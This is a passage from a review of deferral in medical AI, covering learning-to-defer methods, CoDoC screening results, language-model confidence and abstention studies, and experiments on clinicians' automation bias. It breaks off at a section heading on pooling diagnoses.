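With the same 50-to-1 costs and a clinician who is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 98% to 93%. A hospital could still apply this as an ordinary confidence threshold if clinicians were equally reliable on every case, but they aren't. In the hypothetical cases below, the losses are in units of one review:

| Case | Model right | Clinician right | Loss if the model answers | Loss if it defers |
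|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question about a dose | 97% | 95% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rash in a poorly lit photograph | 80% | 95% | 10 | 3.5 |
| Early symptoms that fit several diseases | 70% | 71% | 15 | 15.5 |

Only the rash is worth deferring, because the clinician barely helps with the vague symptoms. But a system that defers every case below a confidence threshold can't defer the rash alone. It is less confident about the vague symptoms, so any threshold high enough to defer the rash defers them too.

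In learning to defer, a developer collects past cases with the model's output, the clinician's decision and the correct answer, then trains a rule to choose whichever of the two is more likely to be right on a new case. Some methods train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together. Others train only the rule, which is easier when the model comes from an outside company.

A learned rule can also reduce the number of deferrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to an earlier learning-to-defer method. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, the new version deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96.

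A learned rule did only slightly better than a fixed threshold in one direct comparison. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) tested both on 500 sentences from medical case reports, some of which described harmful drug reactions. BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, classified each sentence or passed it to GPT-5-nano. The learned rule used BioBERT's confidence and features such as sentence length and words like "induced" and "severe". Its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.921 for the best fixed threshold and 0.911 for BioBERT alone. Kondadadi and Ortega caution that differences below 0.01 may not be statistically significant. The rule also did not use the main advantage of learning to defer, because it predicted only whether BioBERT was wrong and not whether GPT-5-nano would be right.

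### A learned rule for screening images

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC. It works with image classifiers, which give each scan a score for how likely disease is, and uses only that score to decide whether to accept the classifier's result or pass the scan to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested it on mammograms and chest X-rays in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*.

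The developer first chooses a weight λ for sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and gives the remaining 1 − λ to specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. If the classifier calls a scan suspicious, deferral changes the outcome only when the clinician would clear it. That helps if the woman is healthy and does harm if she has cancer. For a scan with score *s*, the rule therefore defers when

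$$(1-\lambda)\, f(s, \text{clinician clears} \mid \text{healthy}) > \lambda\, f(s, \text{clinician clears} \mid \text{cancer})$$

Here *f* is how common that combination of score and decision was among past scans of healthy women or women with cancer. A corresponding rule applies to scans that the classifier clears.

Cancers are rare in screening, and the data used to fit the British rule included only 243 of them. With so few, many pairs of score thresholds can fit the past cases equally well. Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed the distributions so that the choice of thresholds depended less on a few scans.

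They tested the rule on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the result.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
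| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading and favored specificity, it had slightly higher sensitivity and specificity than double reading and cut radiologists' workload by 66%. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the results table imply a reduction of about 20%.

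Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single radiologist was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. That claim is less convincing because this version found 64.4% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 women in the test. The researchers set a margin of five percentage points for counting a result as inferior. Whether fewer false alarms make up for about 13 more missed cancers depends on the harm each causes, and many screening programs would probably decide that they don't.

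The chest X-ray results show that a learned rule can't always help. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial tuberculosis classifiers. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement. Deferral helps only if the clinician and the machine make different mistakes and the score helps indicate which of them is right. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later study of liver scarring, found a clear difference of this kind, with radiologists better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model better at early scarring.

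The CoDoC study simulated deferral to clinicians by looking up what radiologists had originally decided about each deferred mammogram. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore described the medical settings as hypothetical when it announced the work. Radiologists may read a case differently when they know a machine has declined it, and experiments have examined how clinicians react to deferral.

### Deferral with language models

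A language model can give the clinician an explanation along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025) call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their system reads a written report of a spine scan and judges whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels of the lower back. If it is unsure, it defers and gives the clinician its estimate, along with one reason the narrowing might be present and one reason it might not.

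The researchers used a 13-billion-parameter open model that needed about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a hospital could run it on its own computers. They trained it on a larger model's answers, after removing those that contradicted the correct labels. They then compared the model's stated probability of disease with one that a small classifier learned to estimate from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it generates text. They measured the certainty of both estimates as 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is zero at 50% and one at 0% or 100%.

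On 540 test judgments, the hidden-state estimate had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the stated probability. It was also slightly better for choosing which cases to defer. As the system deferred more of its least certain judgments, accuracy on the rest averaged 99.7% with the hidden-state estimate and 98.8% with the stated probability. But about 95% of the labels were negative, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 95% of the time. The accuracy figures also cover only the judgments the model kept, and don't measure how well people handled the ones it deferred.

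A pilot study partly addressed this with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them a spine specialist, who judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. They gave their own answer first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. Every participant became more accurate with guidance. But no group was told only that the model disagreed, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. If a participant and the model made the same mistake, the participant received no guidance and the error went uncorrected.

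### When another model takes the deferred cases

"Deferral to a specialist" can mean deferral to another model rather than a person. In *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether small lung growths called nodules were malignant. It passed uncertain cases to an image classifier trained for that task, and no clinician reviewed them.

The language model did not see the scan. It read a fixed sentence describing the nodule's size, location, edges, texture and other features, and stated a confidence *c*. The system then recalibrated this number with a method called Platt scaling:

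$$\hat{p} = \sigma\!\left(A \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + B\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The developer fits *A* and *B* on cases with known diagnoses. If *A* were 0.47 and *B* were zero, for example, a stated 98% would become 86%. The system accepts the language model's answer when the recalibrated probability is far enough above or below 50%.

The language model settled 76.5% of the cases, and the combined system had an F1 score of 88.2%. This is a promising way to reserve a specialized program for harder cases, but weaker evidence that a language model can save radiologists work, because the sentence it read came from a structured description of the nodule that radiologists normally produce. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with simple statistics from the image, the AUROCs of five language models ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing.

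### Stated confidence as a gate on brain scans

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent failure of a confidence threshold. The researchers asked eight open models whether single brain MRI slices showed a tumor or gross abnormality, and how confident they were. The test had 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. The researchers used the stated confidence for selective prediction, which they trace to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option". They measured what the models would keep but did not have clinicians read the deferred slices.

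For the glioma patients, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. At an error limit of 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. Recalibration could not have helped, because it changes the scores but not their order.

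The model's confidence mostly depended on which answer it gave. Across both groups, Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it answered "yes", reporting an abnormality, and 90.5% when it answered "no". These averages were the same for correct and incorrect answers. A threshold on such a score does little more than accept all the "yes" answers and defer all the "no" answers.

Whether it is safe to accept a model's "yes" answers without a clinician depends on how common abnormal slices are among the patients. In glioma patients, Gemma-4-12B identified 62% of the abnormal slices and correctly cleared 70% of the normal ones. If 700 of 1,000 slices are abnormal, about the proportion in the glioma group, it answers "yes" for 431 abnormal and 89 normal slices, so 17% of its "yes" answers are wrong. If only 100 are abnormal, the same rates give a "yes" for 62 abnormal and 268 normal slices, and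 81% of those answers are wrong. A hospital that tested the system on patients with known tumors and then used it for general screening could be accepting the answers most likely to be wrong.

Testing only on healthy people would be misleading in the opposite way, because a model that rarely reports a tumor makes few errors when nobody has one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% error limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, but it found only 4% of the abnormal slices in the glioma patients.

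These models may look worse than they are because the correct answers came from outlines drawn using several types of scan, and an outlined abnormality may not be visible on the single slice a model saw. But four of the models still missed the 5% target when the researchers kept only large lesions and normal slices far from any marked area. The study did not test the strongest closed models, token probabilities or sample agreement, so it is evidence against relying on these open models' stated confidence, not against deferral in general.

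### When another question is the better remedy

The vague symptoms in the earlier table are a poor case for deferral because the clinician also has too little information. A blood test might help more than a second opinion. Asking for more information is worthwhile when the loss from asking plus the expected loss afterwards is lower than the loss from answering or deferring now.

Suppose the model is 90% sure of a diagnosis, and an error is still as bad as 50 clinician reviews. If each review counts as a loss of 1, answering now has an expected loss of 5, and deferring has a loss of 1 if the clinician is always right. Suppose also that a test, which adds a loss of 0.2, would raise the model's confidence to 99.5% in six cases out of ten, and the system would defer the other four. Testing first then has the lowest expected loss, 0.75 (0.2 for the test, 0.6 × 0.25 for the remaining errors and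 0.4 × 1 for the reviews).

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether language models choose well between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more item of information and deferring to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the information revealed, which gave 200 situations. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra without telling the models how much information was missing.

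At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information 80% of the time when it had a quarter of the record, and still did so 50% of the time when it had the whole record. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the record.

Yang and Wu then compared the items Qwen chose with randomly chosen ones. Across 105 requests, Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after receiving the item it chose and 57% of the time after a random item, a difference of uncertain statistical significance. Those diagnoses were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%. Choosing its own item may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is no sign that it made the diagnoses more reliable.

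They also compared Qwen's three options with a simpler choice between deciding and abstaining. With the simpler choice, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With the option to ask, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but made 12 new ones, so wrong diagnoses fell only to 30, while correct diagnoses fell to 78. Some of the lost diagnoses may have been rightly deferred, since the data don't show when a clinician should have taken over, and no clinician handled the deferred cases. Still, the option to ask is of limited use if the model can't tell when an answer would change the diagnosis.

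Sometimes a system can get the information it needs by waiting instead of asking. *DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) trained a small model to decide when a medical conversation contained enough information to suggest a diagnosis. The paper uses "defer" to mean waiting for more of the conversation, not calling a clinician, who is already there. Training penalized a wrong first diagnosis more than never giving one. The first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of simulated ambulance calls, but in only 51.2% of recorded history-taking examinations. In the examinations, a large share of confident-sounding suggestions were still wrong despite the waiting.

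### Models that answer when they should abstain

A deferral system can fail because the model rarely defers. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built the MedAbstain benchmark to test this on medical multiple-choice questions. They altered questions to make them harder to answer reliably and gave models an explicit option to abstain. They also measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which keeps a larger set of plausible answers when a model is less certain.

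Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain improved safe abstention much more than altering the questions did, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. Developers can add such an option easily, so they probably should, but it is not enough alone. In the earlier test that removed the right answer from each question, models chose "insufficient information" at most 38% of the time.

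Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will defer the right cases either. *OmniMed-Jev* trained a medical image model to give a probability for each possible answer directly instead of writing its answer as text. This reduced the calibration error on image classification from 0.26 to 0.08. But when the researchers added "none" as a possible answer, the model gave it an average probability of 40% when its decision was right and 17% when it was wrong. A system that deferred cases with a high probability of "none" would have sent clinicians mostly cases the model had answered correctly.

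### Rare conditions can disappear in the average

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but dangerously overconfident for a rare disease. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a score of 98%. Of these, 980 concern common conditions and are right 99% of the time, while 20 concern a rare condition and are right half the time. About 980 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the score looks accurate. But if one error is as bad as 50 clinician reviews, the expected loss from answering each rare case equals 25 reviews. The system still answers these cases because their score is 98%.

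*OmniMed-Jev* cites work on clinical classification by Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026). They found that miscalibration differed between conditions, which made abstention harmful for the under-represented ones even when the overall calibration error looked small.

Strong and colleagues proposed a calibration measure that makes the problem easier to see. With 95% negative cases, the usual expected calibration error mostly reflects calibration on negatives. Their version gives part of the weight equally to all *M* groups:

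$$\text{weight}_m = (1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{M}$$

With γ at 0.3, the calibration error of the best hidden-state estimate rose from 0.01 to 0.08 because the new measure gave more weight to less common predictions. The predictions themselves did not change. The measure still groups predictions by probability rather than by disease, so a hospital would also need to check calibration separately for each important condition, if it has enough cases.

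### When clinicians have too little time

The cost rule assumes that a clinician is available whenever a case is worth reviewing. If 300 cases a day qualify and the staff can review only 100, the system should send those with the largest expected benefit, (1 − *p* − *h*)*C*ₑ. Sending the 100 cases with the lowest confidence could waste much of the staff's time on cases where the clinician would do no better than the system.

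Setting a system to miss fewer cases can take up much more of clinicians' time. When CoDoC deferred to a single radiologist, the version set for specificity needed about 150 human readings per 1,000 women, while the version set for sensitivity needed about 340. The more sensitive version found 72.6% of the cancers, up from 64.4%, but specificity fell from 96.5% to 91.8%, so more healthy women would also have needed follow-up tests.

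Developers often report the share of cases that no longer need a clinician. In the liver study, the system reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Such figures can overstate the time saved. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that the share of slices a model answers does not measure clinical workload. If the deferred cases are harder than average, each will probably take longer to review, so removing 80% of the cases could reduce the work by much less than 80%.

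## How do clinicians respond when the AI is confidently wrong or declines to answer?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice, although how often varies enormously between experiments. Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong helps. But in the most direct test so far, clinicians who knew that the AI had declined to answer missed more treatments than they did with no AI. Confidence scores and explanations only sometimes help doctors tell right advice from wrong.

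### The assumption behind simulated deferral

Most estimates of how well deferral works come from simulations like the CoDoC study, which assume that a clinician who learns that the AI has abstained will decide exactly as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians chose treatments for patients drawn from 45 written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real hospital records. Three common causes of this condition, which can occur in any combination, are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with intravenous diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. Each patient therefore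 required three separate decisions.

The AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant the cause was likely. Every clinician handled three cases without the AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one score was likely to mislead. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores, while the patient's other scores stayed visible.

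To decide which scores to hide, the researchers used the known diagnoses, which no hospital would have for a new patient. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. Of the 107 scores they left visible, 91% were right. This near-perfect rule let them study how clinicians react to deferral without the separate problem of finding the AI's mistakes. For the 28 decisions where the AI was mostly wrong, the results were:

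| | Correct treatment decisions | Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | Missed a treatment the patient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The misleading scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered five points, and the remaining gap of seven could be due to chance. The rate of unneeded treatment returned almost exactly to its original level, but the rate of missed treatment stayed 11 points above its own, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues argue that a missed treatment may be the worse error in this condition, since delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

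Deferral looks better on the study's planned main outcome, diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the misleading scores and 62% with those scores withheld. Under deferral, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not statistically significant, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. We would expect roughly this pattern if clinicians took the deferral message as weak evidence that the patient didn't have the disease.

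Deferral was probably the best of the three arrangements for overall accuracy, even though it increased the most worrying type of error. For the 107 scores that were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without the AI, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting both sets of decisions by their size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without the AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. A real system would withhold the wrong scores much less reliably, so some of this benefit would disappear.

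### Why clinicians may read an abstention as a "no"

An obvious explanation is that clinicians misunderstood the deferral message, and Jabbour and colleagues tried to rule this out. Before seeing any AI scores, clinicians in the deferral group had to say whether a deferral meant that the AI thought the disease was absent, that it thought the disease was present, or that it was giving no opinion and they should assess the patient themselves. They couldn't continue until they chose the last answer. But someone could pass this test and still be swayed by a blank space a few minutes later, and the researchers concede that they can't be certain everyone fully understood.

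The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. This could explain why an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues found that deferral could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. Its participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, so no visible score could draw attention away from a hidden one.

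Radiologists can react similarly when an AI system marks nothing on a scan. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which false AI suggestions, but not correct ones, changed how radiologists searched the images. According to the report, an image without an AI flag may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer because radiologists search it less thoroughly. An AI that flags nothing has classified the image as normal, whereas one that defers has made no classification, but the two can look much the same on a busy screen.

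In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool before did better when the AI deferred than those who had not. Among the 181 who had never used one, missed treatments rose from 30% without the AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy recovered fully to 61%. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians. The survey asked about decision support tools in general, so some of these clinicians may have used only much simpler software.

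Longer medical training did not similarly protect against missed treatments, which rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among the physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The misleading scores themselves lowered accuracy more in the second group, by 18 points compared with 10 for physicians.

These results come from a roughly 20-minute online survey. Clinicians treating real patients face more pressure to get the answer right, and they can order another test or come back to the patient later. Participants also always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference between the conditions.

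### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a trial of language-model advice among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

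Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, giving points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

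The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the whole 14-point difference came from the other three cases, where it would have been about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

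The trial's comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore be a missed benefit rather than harm, so the trial doesn't show that physicians did 14 points worse than they would have done alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes the result as a loss of 14 to 18 points despite training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it.

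The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists lost far more accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
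|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They had already come to trust the tool, which probably made the effect larger than it would be with a tool whose mistakes they had seen. But a hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that didn't first earn its doctors' trust.

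Doctors may keep misplaced trust in an AI even when they see what happens to their patients. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the 105 physicians saw each outcome immediately.

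After 60 patients, the physicians still believed the AI's labels. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. Following the AI kept them from seeing the evidence against it, because they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

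This was a harsh test because the label was the only information the physicians had about each patient. In practice, a doctor would also know the patient's history and how the drug works. But the same problem arises there whenever a doctor's treatment decisions determine which outcomes the doctor sees.

Clinicians can also be as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it. The study reports this difference as significant, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were about a third of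 a point more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human.

### When clinicians ignore the AI

Some clinicians make the opposite mistake. To separate the two, researchers look only at cases where the AI's answer could change the outcome. They measure how often clinicians who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often those who start with a right answer keep it against wrong advice. Two studies of doctors who treat skin disease came to very different results:

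| Study | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 10% | 86% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 64% | 65% |

The dermatologists in the first study were largely unaffected by the AI's mistakes but gained almost nothing from its correct answers. With the AI's help, the physicians in the second study improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, correcting 110 answers but changing 23 from right to wrong. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would prefer the second result, probably rightly, but it would not see the 23 new errors.

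*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. The radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If both come from the same misleading shadow on an X-ray, for example, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

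Doctors' automation bias therefore varies with the task, the tool and how the tool has performed so far. A hospital can't assume that its clinicians will accept wrong advice as often as the mammogram readers did, or reject correct advice as often as the dermatologists did. It would need to measure both kinds of error.

### Do confidence scores and hedges help?

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said the two most important things for an AI to display are its confidence level and a heatmap, which colors the parts of an image that the AI flags as suspicious.

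Seeing a low confidence score doesn't necessarily make clinicians more skeptical. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust in the AI's decisions was 6.95 when it displayed high confidence and 6.96 when it displayed low confidence. Their trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't. Clinicians would therefore tend to trust an AI most when it agreed with them, even if they were both wrong and the clinician needed a warning.

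A smaller study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), showed five medical experts images of blood cells with the AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance, which seems right. But without a group that saw no scores, we can't tell whether the scores helped.

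Hedged wording has a more consistent effect, but often an unhelpful one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews experiments with general users and describes a study in which hedging lowered both confidence and acceptance without making people more accurate. Hedging did help in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because half of the advice was wrong.

Suppose a vague warning leads a doctor to reject one answer in ten, regardless of whether it is right. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the doctor rejects five wrong answers and five right ones. If ten are wrong, the doctor rejects one wrong answer and nine right ones. So a warning that helps with a poor model could do harm with a good one, unless it appears mainly on wrong answers. That requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones well, and the stated confidence of most models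 doesn't.

The same review cites a finding by Rechkemmer and Yin that whether people accept a model's answers depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on the model's stated confidence. A doctor who has watched a tool get 30 cases right may pay little attention to a stated confidence of 60% on the next one.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation gives a doctor something to check, but a good explanation of a wrong answer can be worse than no explanation. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better-written reasoning made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but it was also associated with 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model misidentified a solitary fibrous tumor, an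 uncommon growth, as a synovial sarcoma and explained the scan persuasively. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. High model confidence was also associated with better decisions, so confidence can be informative in some settings.

The format of the explanation also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

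| GPT-4's output | Its own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so radiologists stop looking for one that isn't on it. This is striking because listing several possibilities is standard medical practice and might seem a natural way to express uncertainty.

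They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with the full reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare answer. Part of the reasoning's advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned. The benefit remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but disappeared in another that kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, which is too few to settle the question.

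Results for heatmaps conflict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 points, and by about nine when an explanation accompanied them. Heatmaps helped more in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, where they cut junior radiologists' rate of automation bias on manipulated cases from 41.7% to 20.0%.

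### What could reduce automation bias?

Training is the most commonly proposed remedy, but the Pakistani trial shows that physicians could still be misled by wrong AI advice after 20 hours of it. Practice with a particular tool may work better than general instruction, as the results for experienced clinicians hint, but only if clinicians encounter cases where the tool fails and find out that it failed. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues had plenty of practice but learned little from it.

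Another approach is to force clinicians to stop and think. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial without AI in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people question their first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Chanda and colleagues ran a closer test, in which physicians had to judge whether each cited source supported the AI's answer before they could change their own. This protected them well only when they found the sources unconvincing. A compulsory check seems to help only if the clinician can see what is wrong with the evidence. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's.

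The best evidence for a countermeasure comes from a later trial by the group in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases each, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating for each recommendation, shown with a colored light and averaged from three language models of different families.

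According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light comes with a caution. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% would average 70% and turn the light red.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This suggests that an inexpensive on-screen warning can help when it is specific to the case and comes from something other than the model that gave the advice. The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

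The result may not carry over to errors that models make on their own. The researchers planted these errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. The ensemble studies found that several models often make the same error when the errors are not planted, and the light could then turn green beside a wrong answer. A doctor who had come to rely on the light might question that answer even less than before. A stronger test would use the model's real errors and report separately how often the light was red for wrong answers and for right ones.

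The simplest remedy to try for the harm caused by deferral itself is a clearer message. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, and a hospital could change the on-screen message from "the model defers to you" to something like "pneumonia not assessed, please check for it". This might reduce missed treatments but could also lead clinicians to give unnecessary antibiotics, so a trial would have to count both. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training so that clinicians keep considering the deferred conditions. Hiding all of the AI's scores whenever one is unreliable would remove the contrast between visible and missing scores, but it would also withhold correct scores that were helping.

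## Is it better for clinician and AI to judge separately?

In most of these experiments, clinicians saw the AI's output before they settled on an answer, so it could influence them. Independent aggregation avoids this by collecting the two judgments separately and then combining them. In simulations, it has usually been more accurate than giving clinicians the AI's advice, mainly because it makes better use of the AI's correct answers. It is worse than advice at overturning the AI's mistakes. When a model is far more accurate than the clinicians, a simple vote with them can lower accuracy.

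### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and models

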